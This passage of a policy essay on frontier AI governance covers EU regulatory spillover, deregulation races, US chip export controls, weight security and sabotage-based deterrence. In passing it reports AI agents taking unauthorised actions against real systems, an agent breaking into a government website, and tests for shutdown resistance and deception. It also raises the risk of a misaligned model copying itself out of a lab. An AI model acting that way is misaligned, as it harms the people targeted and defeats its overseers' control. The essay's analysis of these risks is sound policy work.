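Gan's simulations hold the follower's path fixed, but one country's rules can change what companies and governments do in another. A company that must meet a strict rule in one large market may find it easiest to follow that rule everywhere, and other parliaments may copy the law. But a government may also loosen its own rules because it fears losing investment or military position to a country with fewer rules.

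### The Brussels effect

In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called the spread of strict EU rules to other countries the Brussels effect, after the city where the EU's main institutions are based. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) published the first full study of the idea for AI, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, while the AI Act was still a draft. They distinguish a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules in countries that don't require it, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules.

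A company facing a new EU rule decides whether to stay in Europe and, if it stays, whether to sell one version of its product or two. Suppose it earns 30 in Europe and 70 elsewhere, and complying costs 5. Keeping a separate version for the rest of the world costs k, while selling the European version everywhere costs L in lost sales and extra work abroad.

- Leaving Europe earns 70.
- Selling two versions earns 95 − k.
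- Selling the European version everywhere earns 95 − L.

The rule spreads if L is smaller than both k and 25. If the rule requires a different model, k might be 10 and L might be 3, so everyone gets the European model. If it requires only extra paperwork, k might be 0.5 and L might be 1, so only European customers get the paperwork.

Bradford gives five conditions for the effect, which Siegmann and Anderljung broaden somewhat. Frontier AI meets them unevenly.

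1. The market must be too valuable to leave. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, and took the remark back within days. OpenAI has since signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. So have Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* A Chinese company that gives its models away has fewer European sales to lose.
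2. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or there is nothing to spread. Europe's are. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer. They conclude that only the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, though their own detailed count includes a similar article in a South Korean law of 2025.
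3. The regulator must be able to write workable rules and enforce them. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and order independent evaluations with access to source code. But World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* points out that Europe still lacks most of the bodies that are supposed to assess AI systems, and expects evaluation to fall back on American methods. The shortage matters more for high-risk products such as medical devices than for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises itself.
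4. The rule must apply to something that can't easily move away. A customer in Munich stays in Munich, so a rule on what companies may sell there is hard to escape. A training run can move to Texas. Siegmann and Anderljung add that demand must also hold up if compliance makes the product dearer or worse.
5. Separate versions must be expensive. This is the most disputed condition for frontier AI.

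Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI rules will spread abroad as privacy law did. Joel Christoph argues that privacy law spread because companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and keeping a weaker system for other markets would then have saved them nothing. AI is different, in this view, because the expensive part is the model, and a company can use the same model everywhere while changing its risk assessments and disclosures for each market. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so tailoring them to each market would cost more than applying them everywhere.

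Both sides have a point, because only some of the code's duties clearly help people outside Europe. Protecting a model's parameters from theft does, as does training the model to refuse requests for help with a pathogen, but a report to the AI Office about a serious incident may help nobody in Australia. As *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes, a laboratory's compliance team can therefore choose to prepare documents for Europe alone or documents that other regulators could also accept.

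### What has spread so far

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, has clearly influenced AI companies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that providers of language models still use its terms in their privacy policies. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. However, privacy policies are unlikely to discuss safety rules, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied for only a few months.

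Most leading American developers signed the code of practice, but much of the influence ran from American companies to the EU. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published plans for testing dangerous capabilities before anyone drafted the code, and the drafters built on those plans. Europe added the risk of a fine if a company quietly drops these practices when competition gets fiercer. That could be valuable in a race, though outsiders will struggle to tell which practices a company would otherwise have dropped. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

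Some companies have offered different versions in different markets, or withheld a product from some of them. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, doesn't allow people or companies based in the EU to use the models directly, although they may use products that others build on them. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for several months, until spring 2025. Neither case is strong evidence about the AI Act's effects, because Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and Meta had complained mainly of uncertainty about privacy law.

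Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's rules to have their strongest de facto effect abroad on high-risk systems, which the Commission estimated make up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. The EU has postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027, so the forecast is still untested.

Few legislatures have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the main imitator but casts doubt on its regulators' ability to enforce its law. Schwab and colleagues find that other countries have borrowed the EU's class of high-risk systems, but that none has adopted its class of general-purpose models by name. Only 22 percent of the provisions they mapped are binding law. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would require models to be tested, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that Chile's bill was unlikely to go further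 in its present form. One said that the bill was close to the European law and that academics, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

Resistance to copying has causes besides lobbying. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites critics who argue that rules written for Europe can fit badly with the economies, social norms and enforcement capacity of poorer countries. Even a faithful copy may change little. Siegmann and Anderljung report that more than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on product liability, although it had led to little significant litigation in Europe.

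Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the US federal government was unlikely to copy the EU's AI Act and that California was more likely to. California passed a law on frontier models in 2025, but it does not closely follow the Act. Its central terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the Act, according to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite. China, which Siegmann and Anderljung thought more likely than the United States to borrow from the EU, had its own rules for generative AI in force a year before the Act.

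Countries can also arrive at similar laws without copying each other. Turobov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, describes a study of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies including the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. The bodies shared aims such as accountability and data protection but disagreed about methods. Turobov attributes the shared aims to common problems rather than negotiation. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, contrasts the hope that the Act will set a world standard with the view that it is one approach among several, from which regulators elsewhere can learn. The record since 2022 fits the second view better.

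### Why rules on products travel further than rules on training

A regulator can buy access to a foreign AI model, test it, and bar it if it fails. But regulators in Brussels can't watch a training run in Texas or Hangzhou unless the company or its government allows it. Similarly, a country can test an imported car's brakes at the port but can't see how the factory abroad treats its waste water.

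The AI Act regulates some of what developers do before they sell a model. Its requirements to test the largest models and protect them from theft also apply to foreign developers that sell in Europe, so they affect work in California.

These duties don't apply to a model that a company keeps for itself, like the one behind the Medicare breach. If such a model speeds up research enough, it may be worth more to the company than all its European sales. Companies can also choose their customers, since Europe can set conditions for selling a model but can't make a foreign company sell one. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws, to a group that included Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complains that such early access helps only firms already large enough to be included.

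A product rule also requires a foreign government to concede less than a limit on training does. The US government may dislike it when the EU fines an American company, but the fine doesn't restrict American research. A European limit on training in the United States would affect work that both parties in Congress regard as a matter of national security.

### Mutually assured deregulation

Governments that compete by loosening rules can end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where all have weak rules and none has gained an advantage. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues that AI policy is heading there. He describes a belief he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, that every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. A government that holds this belief will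 deregulate now and plan to fix the resulting problems after it has won.

China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required every service to get a licence in advance. The final version dropped this requirement but kept security assessments and strict content controls. China seems to have loosened the rules that slowed its companies while keeping those that protect the Communist Party.

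Abiri says the belief rests on three promises, and he rejects all of them. He doubts the promise of a lasting lead because, like Arbel and Tokson, he thinks AI knowledge spreads too fast. On a ranking in which people compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri concludes that countries that deregulate for speed accept permanent risks in return for a temporary benefit.

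But nearly two years later the United States still leads by four to nine months. Rivals copy each advance quickly, but American companies keep making new ones, so a country can stay ahead for years even though its lead from any single advance is brief. Abiri's claim is more convincing if it covers only the burst of speed from cutting safety rules. That would gain a country some months, but a follower that learns from the leader would soon make up part of them.

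Abiri counters the claim that deregulation makes companies much faster with cases in which regulation and speed went together. The US drug regulator's median review time for a new medicine fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process in 1992 and later. Firms that completed tests in a British scheme for new financial products attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. IBM reported that common standards for recording where data came from cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent.

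These cases prove less than he wants. The drug regulator became faster partly because companies' fees paid for more reviewers, which shows that a well-funded regulator works faster than a poorly funded one, but not that review is quicker than no review. Firms that complete a test successfully were probably better than their peers to begin with, and IBM has a commercial interest because it sells tools for managing AI. His Chinese example is stronger. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months in 2023 while officials assessed it, but once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models were cleared within weeks. China's companies have stayed within months of the frontier under binding rules that their American rivals don't face.

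The last promise is that being first makes a country safer on balance. Abiri replies that weaker oversight helps attackers. In the short term, it makes cyberattacks and machine-made propaganda easier, and in the medium term, it removes checks such as the screening of DNA orders. In the long term, it leads companies to deploy AI that nobody can control. He concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought a decisive advantage, such as the ability to secure all critical infrastructure. The dispute, as in the race models, is therefore about how much being first is worth.

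### How much capability regulation costs

The best case against Abiri starts from the short lead he cites. If American companies are four to nine months ahead, a rule that delays each of them by two months uses up a fifth to a half of that lead. Compliance also takes engineers away from research, and it burdens small companies most because they can't spread the cost over billions in sales. Investors can then move their money to a country with fewer rules. Abiri admits that bad rules do this damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks bore a disproportionate share.

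The most careful evidence comes from privacy law. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that after the GDPR took effect in 2018, young technology companies in Europe raised less money, in fewer deals, relative to American ones. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimate that the law drove about a third of the apps in Google's store off the market and halved the arrival of new ones. Because both papers look for a change when the law took effect, they give stronger evidence of cause than a simple comparison of countries would. But they mainly concern small companies that depend on personal data, whereas frontier developers have billions to spend and could easily afford a compliance department.

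Critics of the AI Act most often make a weaker comparison. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* counts 40 large foundation models from American companies in a single year, 15 from Chinese companies and three from the EU, and argues that the Act seems designed to widen this gap. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic* objects that many of the Act's provisions had not yet taken effect, so it could hardly explain the lag. Fear of a coming law can also deter investors, but Britain, Canada and Japan have no comparable law, and Schwab and colleagues find no frontier developer based in any of them either. Bradford blames Europe's weakness on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, rigid labour markets and restrictive immigration policy, which would have held back its AI companies with or without the Act.

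A rule's effect on a race between states depends largely on whether it delays a model's sale or its development. A two-month check before a model goes on sale costs the developer two months of sales, but its researchers can use the model in the meantime. A two-month halt in training delays the capability itself. The EU's and China's rules for frontier models are mostly of the first kind, so they do little to reduce a country's lead or slow a race.

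### Why Brussels postponed its own rules

European governments loosened the AI Act in 2026, and many observers saw American pressure behind it. The Parliament approved the changes in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the national governments followed on 29 June. The changes set dates for the delays that the Commission had proposed for high-risk systems and took machinery out of the Act's direct reach. They also tightened some rules, banning apps that make fake nude images of real people and giving companies less time to start labelling AI-generated content.

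Several causes could explain the delay. The governments' announcement, EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, mentions competitiveness and refers to a report by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who had warned that Europe was falling behind. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes European leaders who feared that American deregulation would leave Europe behind. The law firm King & Spalding says the delay came because the standards and other tools companies needed to comply weren't ready. The Parliament cited legal uncertainty.

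The changes legislators made help to separate these causes. Unfinished standards call for a delay, and companies mostly got a delay. If legislators had mainly feared losing the AI race, the obvious duties to cut were those on frontier models, but they kept them, and the AI Office's power to enforce them began in August as planned. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only gave itself more time. Competition probably helped win support for the delay, and it explains the machinery exemption better than late standards do. It has not yet led Europe to give up its rules for the most capable models.

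Britain is a clearer case of undercutting. According to Abiri, its ministers put off a comprehensive AI bill partly because they worried that strict rules would scare away investment. But competitive pressure doesn't always prevent regulation. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, although supporters had argued that the country needed the ban to beat China.

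### What other states can change in Washington and Beijing

Anton Leicht argues, in Schwab and colleagues' summary, that middle powers (countries without a frontier developer) should stop trying to constrain frontier development through their own laws. He thinks enforcement against American companies is politically fragile and advises these countries to govern how people use AI within their borders. He may be too pessimistic about what these countries can get from companies, but he is mostly right about the two governments.

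Governments with strict rules have the most influence over companies when they control access to their markets. The EU can fine a developer and restrict or recall its model, which could change how American companies test and secure anything they sell there. These powers are weaker against Chinese open-weight models, which Europeans can download whether or not the developer has an office in Europe. Using them against American companies is also risky. A forum post, *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, puts the American share of Europe's cloud market at roughly 70 percent and asks how Europe can discipline companies it depends on so heavily. The United States has also pressed its allies to deregulate, as Abiri notes, so a large fine could start a trade dispute.

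The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are middle powers that control parts of the chip supply chain both the United States and China need. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the memory used with them. The three governments could in principle slow frontier AI everywhere, but their dependence on the United States limits them. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a say in where they go, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection. These countries have used their position mainly to support American restrictions on China, and they seem very unlikely to stop supplying Nvidia to make Washington adopt a safety law.

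Governments can also set conditions as customers. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI requires tests before a system is used and after a major model update. New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception. A supplier that wants the contract has to answer, and may then use the same tests for other customers. But these purchases are a small part of a frontier company's sales, and they don't affect what Chinese or American agencies buy.

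Countries need less permission to do research. Britain's AI Security Institute can test unreleased models only if companies choose to submit them, but anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model, as the institute did with Kimi K3. In July 2026 the institute reported 19 cases in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during ten of its evaluation runs. Several middle powers together could afford more of this work than each could alone, and a cheap safety method they discovered could be useful in both the United States and China, but they couldn't make anyone use it. Schwab and colleagues found 11 jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's can act on what it finds.

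Joint standards could give such findings more weight. Turobov points to the OECD's AI principles, which were non-binding in 2019 and had become a common reference for national strategies by 2024. He argues that countries can cooperate without identical rules if each accepts that the others' methods give equivalent protection. For frontier AI, however, the rules often contain too little to compare. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluation, of which 90 let organisations assess themselves. Most of the provisions name a test without defining a passing result. Only two call for tests of how much a model adds to what a user could already do, which is what matters for biological weapons.

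Middle powers could set those missing pass marks together without waiting for the United States or China. If Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea accepted the same test as the EU, a company that refused it would lose several markets instead of one. In the earlier example, the company might give up 45 by leaving instead of 30, and it would earn less from a separate version for the remaining countries. American companies would probably take the test, as would Chinese companies that want to sell in those countries. Neither government would have to apply the test to models used only within its army or laboratories.

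## Restricting or threatening the rival

The European Union can fine AI companies, but it can do little about how fast Chinese laboratories improve their models. The United States can do more, because American companies design the chips that Chinese laboratories want and train many of the models they learn from. If the United States can slow China, it can also slow its own laboratories without losing its lead. Chip restrictions slow China's own research, while better security and limits on copying slow the spread of advances from American laboratories. A more drastic idea is to threaten to disable the rival's most advanced project.

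### Four years of chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the policy a landmark in relations between the two countries. But the rule had a large loophole, because it restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100 and sold the result to China as the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that officials put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips.

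The limits on chipmaking tools also had gaps. Officials wanted to keep Chinese factories from making processors more advanced than the 14- or 16-nanometre generation (smaller numbers are more advanced), but in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer.

A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the H800 loophole by basing the limits on total processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was poor for training models but good for running them. In December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to its list of restricted buyers, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. Days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's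 *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models.

The Trump administration reversed itself several times in 2025. It blocked sales of the H20 in April (The Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*) and allowed them again in July. In May, after protests from industry and allies, it said it would not enforce the worldwide licensing system. In September it extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm they owned at least half of. China responded in October with sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and weapons manufacturers need. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, both sides backed down, and Washington suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register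 (2025)).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls further. Until January 2026, the bureau presumed it would refuse licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. It now considers each application separately. The rule limits shipments of a chip to China to half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires the buyer to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

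Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes such cloud access as the easiest way around the controls. The department closed much of this route on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H200 processors, counted across all of an operator's linked data centres. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop.

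The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass them on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It also formally repealed most of the 2025 licensing system, including the control on model weights. American law is now stricter about renting chips to a Chinese company to train a model than about exporting a trained model.

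This policy may not last either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), oddly credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Lutnick in a Situation Room meeting earlier in November. Chinese planners have watched Washington ban, allow and ration the same kinds of chips, so they have good reason to want a domestic supply, whichever US faction is winning.

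### What the controls have cost China

Nobody outside the two governments has a reliable count of China's AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts with its cooling and networking, that is roughly a million chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) gives an earlier, much lower estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates cover different periods, so both could be right, but together they mean that enough restricted chips have reached China to supply several frontier laboratories.

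Some chips may have reached China through ordinary businesses such as Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that made deals for about $12 billion of Nvidia chips. The US Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

China's own chip production has not made up the difference. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the export office, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Graylin, who opposes the controls, puts Chinese chips one or two generations behind the best Western ones and concedes that the restrictions on chipmaking tools have limited China's capabilities in the near term.

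The effect on Chinese models is harder to measure. Graylin's main evidence against the controls is that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening them. His latest figure is lower than most estimates for December 2026. Even if it were right, it would not show that the controls failed, because Chinese models might have caught up sooner with unlimited chips. Chips also got past the controls for most of that period, and those that companies bought before each new rule kept working afterwards.

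People who run Chinese laboratories describe a shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Within days of the November rule, Moonshot warned more specifically that its releases would slow if it lost its overseas computing power. SemiAnalysis also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since then. This evidence is early and comes from interested parties, but it suggests that the rental loophole mattered a great deal.

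The controls therefore seem to have left Chinese companies with less computing power and probably delayed their progress at the frontier by some months. The delay can't be estimated more precisely because no study has compared China's progress with a credible estimate of what it would have been without the controls.

### Keeping models and methods from being copied

Chip controls are of little use if a rival can steal the finished model. A model's weights are stored in files, and a thief who copies them gets the result of a training run that may have cost billions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a laboratory, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware, and defines five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand the best-resourced state agencies, and according to the report, companies will probably need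 government help to reach it.

Better security takes staff and money, and it slows research because fewer people can see the weights or move files freely. Unlike chip controls, it also protects against criminals and makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself out of the laboratory, so the case for it holds even if there is no race with China. Beijing has little reason to retaliate, since China loses only the chance to steal.

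Research ideas are harder to protect than weights. Engineers take them along when they change jobs, and a company that reveals that a method works shows its rivals what to try, as happened with OpenAI's o1. Stricter secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to check a laboratory's safety claims, and it keeps more of the laboratory's safety work from reaching the follower, where Gan's model suggests it would do a lot of good.

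Any paying customer can distill a rival's model by asking it millions of questions and training on the answers, without breaking in. Developers can check customers' identities, look for accounts that ask systematic questions, and hide the model's full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. None of these measures is fully reliable, because one account among thousands may look like any other customer's.

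Graylin doubts that copying explains much of China's progress. He notes that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and that American laboratories distil models too. The American company Cursor, for instance, built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. He adds that distillation from closed American models is easier to detect because it passes through the developer's servers, whereas anyone can copy from an open-weight Chinese model without being detected. This is a fair reason not to measure copying by counting accusations, but it leaves open how much slower Chinese laboratories would be without American models, which is what matters here.

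### How much time these measures buy

Gan calculates what a cautious leader would gain from slowing the follower. In every row of the table, the follower starts six months behind. In the third column, the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing into safety. In the last column, it pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Global risk, 12-month pause | Global risk, longest safe pause |
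|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of its research capacity halved | 13.3 | 28% | 24% |
| Its own research 25% slower | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 25% | 18% |

Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months of catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3. The second change is drastic. Research capacity in the model grows with the square root of computing power, so the follower's computing power would double every year instead of every six months, and after a year it would have half as much as otherwise. This still gains the leader little time, because the shortage builds up slowly and the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader. Controls in force for years could do more, by widening the six-month lead that every row starts with.

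Halving diffusion lowers the global risk by about 11 percentage points. About four of those come from the slower follower, and the other seven come from the leader using the extra time to pause longer. If Washington slows China and then goes ahead at full speed, it gives up those seven points.

The advantage of security over chip controls isn't robust either. Gan shows that, for small changes, cutting the follower's own research by 10 percent adds about 10 percent to the original lead, or 0.6 months to a six-month lead. Cutting diffusion by 10 percent adds 10 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lead, which is also about 0.6 months if the catch-up time is 12 months. But if diffusion supplies only about 40 percent of the follower's progress, that difference is much smaller and the same cut adds less than 0.2 months. Protecting research would then achieve little compared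 with restricting chips. Nobody knows the true share, so a government can't tell which policy deserves more effort.

Gan doesn't address what the measures would cost or whether anyone could carry them out. Halving diffusion might require more secrecy than any company with thousands of employees and millions of customers has ever kept. The percentages also depend on the assumptions that the first country to finish makes everyone safe and that the follower's safety research continues as before, but a company short of chips might cut its safety testing first.

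The follower in the model also doesn't react. Under Gan's simpler formula, the follower could cancel the 1.3 months gained from halving its growth by speeding up its research by about a quarter. This would take a little over 50% more computing power but no new chips, because a government that felt threatened could order its companies to move processors from serving customers to research, or pool them in one national project.

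### Retaliation and other costs

The model omits retaliation, and the rare-earth dispute of 2025 is the clearest example. China's restrictions that spring stopped production at some carmakers, and its October measures helped persuade Washington to suspend a rule it had issued only weeks before. A country can hold its rival back only for as long as it can tolerate the response, and China supplies materials that American industry can't quickly replace. American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response when the Commerce Department tightened the rules again in November 2026, the week Trump was due to visit China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

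The Cairo Review essay puts the cost to chip and toolmaking companies at hundreds of billions of dollars but doesn't show how it reached that figure. Some loss is plausible, since Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 inventory and commitments after the April 2025 ban alone. The essay also warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes their chips. Its author has written with Graylin, so the two critiques are not independent.

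Both argue that the controls drive China to build its own chip industry, which would end American leverage. In May 2024 China set up its third state chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). But it set up the first in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, because it already wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers. The controls sped up a policy that China would have followed in some form anyway, by giving Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided as inferior.

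Advocates of denial can accept most of this if they expect the decisive years to come soon. The prospect of an independent Chinese chip industry in 2035 is a weak argument against controls for someone who expects superintelligence by 2029. If the contest lasts decades, however, the same controls might use up America's leverage too early.

### Threats of sabotage

Chip controls work slowly, and they can't stop a rival that has already gathered enough computing power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a threat that might, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance before it could succeed, and because every state would expect this, none would make the attempt.

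A state would first spy on the rival's project, then covertly damage its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on its power plants or cooling systems, and bomb its data centres only as a last resort. The three think that great powers are already in this situation, because data centres are easy to damage. This is partly why they reject the idea of an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which China would see being built and could attack.

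The proposal would suit a cautious state because it doesn't require the state to be ahead in AI. The United States could slow down for years if it could reliably stop China from using the time to reach superintelligence. However, it would have to accept the same threat against its own laboratories, which are the more likely target as long as they are ahead.

Whether the threat is credible depends on what the threatening state expects from carrying it out. Suppose it believes that the rival project has a 30 percent chance of bringing lasting dominance, that sabotage has a 50 percent chance of stopping it, and that a war would be as bad as being dominated. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the chance that it starts a war is below 15 percent. Later, the chance of dominance might rise to 80 percent. But if the rival has by then copied its model to many sites and sabotage has only a 10 percent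 chance of working, the limit falls to 8 percent. The danger may therefore become great enough to justify an attack only after an attack is unlikely to work.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that nuclear deterrence depends on near-certain destruction after an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage may only delay a project that has backups. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. Advocates can answer that a delay is valuable if a state can repeat the sabotage or use the time to negotiate.

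The trigger is also hard to observe. The main concern in *Superintelligence Strategy* is AI systems that improve their successors with little human involvement. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show whether it is being used for such research or to serve customers. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies could miss a breakthrough in algorithms that needed little extra hardware, or see one where none existed. OpenAI took nearly two months to discover that its own agent had broken into an Australian government website, which suggests that a foreign agency could miss important activity too.

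Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence can work without perfect intelligence or a precise red line, because a state that might be caught already has a reason to hold back. Rivals can also clarify their limits over time, they argue, and critics should compare deterrence with the alternatives, which they consider worse. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence as one safeguard among several, but it is less reassuring about false alarms, because the same vagueness that makes a state cautious can lead its rival to attack a harmless project.

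In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr fear that the doctrine would cause escalation by encouraging early attacks, since each side would want to strike while the other's project was still vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is especially likely if a state can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others, but they still regard carefully designed deterrence as a possible alternative to racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes reducing the danger by making the steps of escalation known in advance and by building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. These measures would limit the damage from a conflict, but they wouldn't prevent a government from retaliating after losing a $50 billion data centre.

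MAIM also conflicts with the other measures in this section. It relies on each state being able to observe and damage its rival's laboratories, but strong security against theft makes both harder. States could secure their model weights while letting rivals observe how they use their chips, but this would require an agreement, and sabotage was supposed to work without one.

### Buying time or provoking a race

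A cautious country in the lead might restrict its rival's access to chips so that it can safely slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a government bent on racing would do the same, since its priorities are to avoid slowing itself and to slow everyone else. Beijing can tell which motive Washington has only by watching what it does at home. So far Beijing has seen a plan called "Winning the Race", a voluntary accord with no limit on the speed of development, and a November rule that, in the text Johnson quotes, is meant to "undermine" the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models. To Beijing, the chip controls therefore look much more like a bid for dominance than a safety measure.

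The danger is greatest if China isn't yet seriously racing, because denying it AI chips could turn a government that mostly wants AI in its factories into one that wants superintelligence for its own protection. Sabotage can have the same effect. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 delayed one route to a bomb but led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme, which Iraq had not had before. This shows that a successful attack can make an opponent more determined, though one case proves little and AI chips differ from a reactor.

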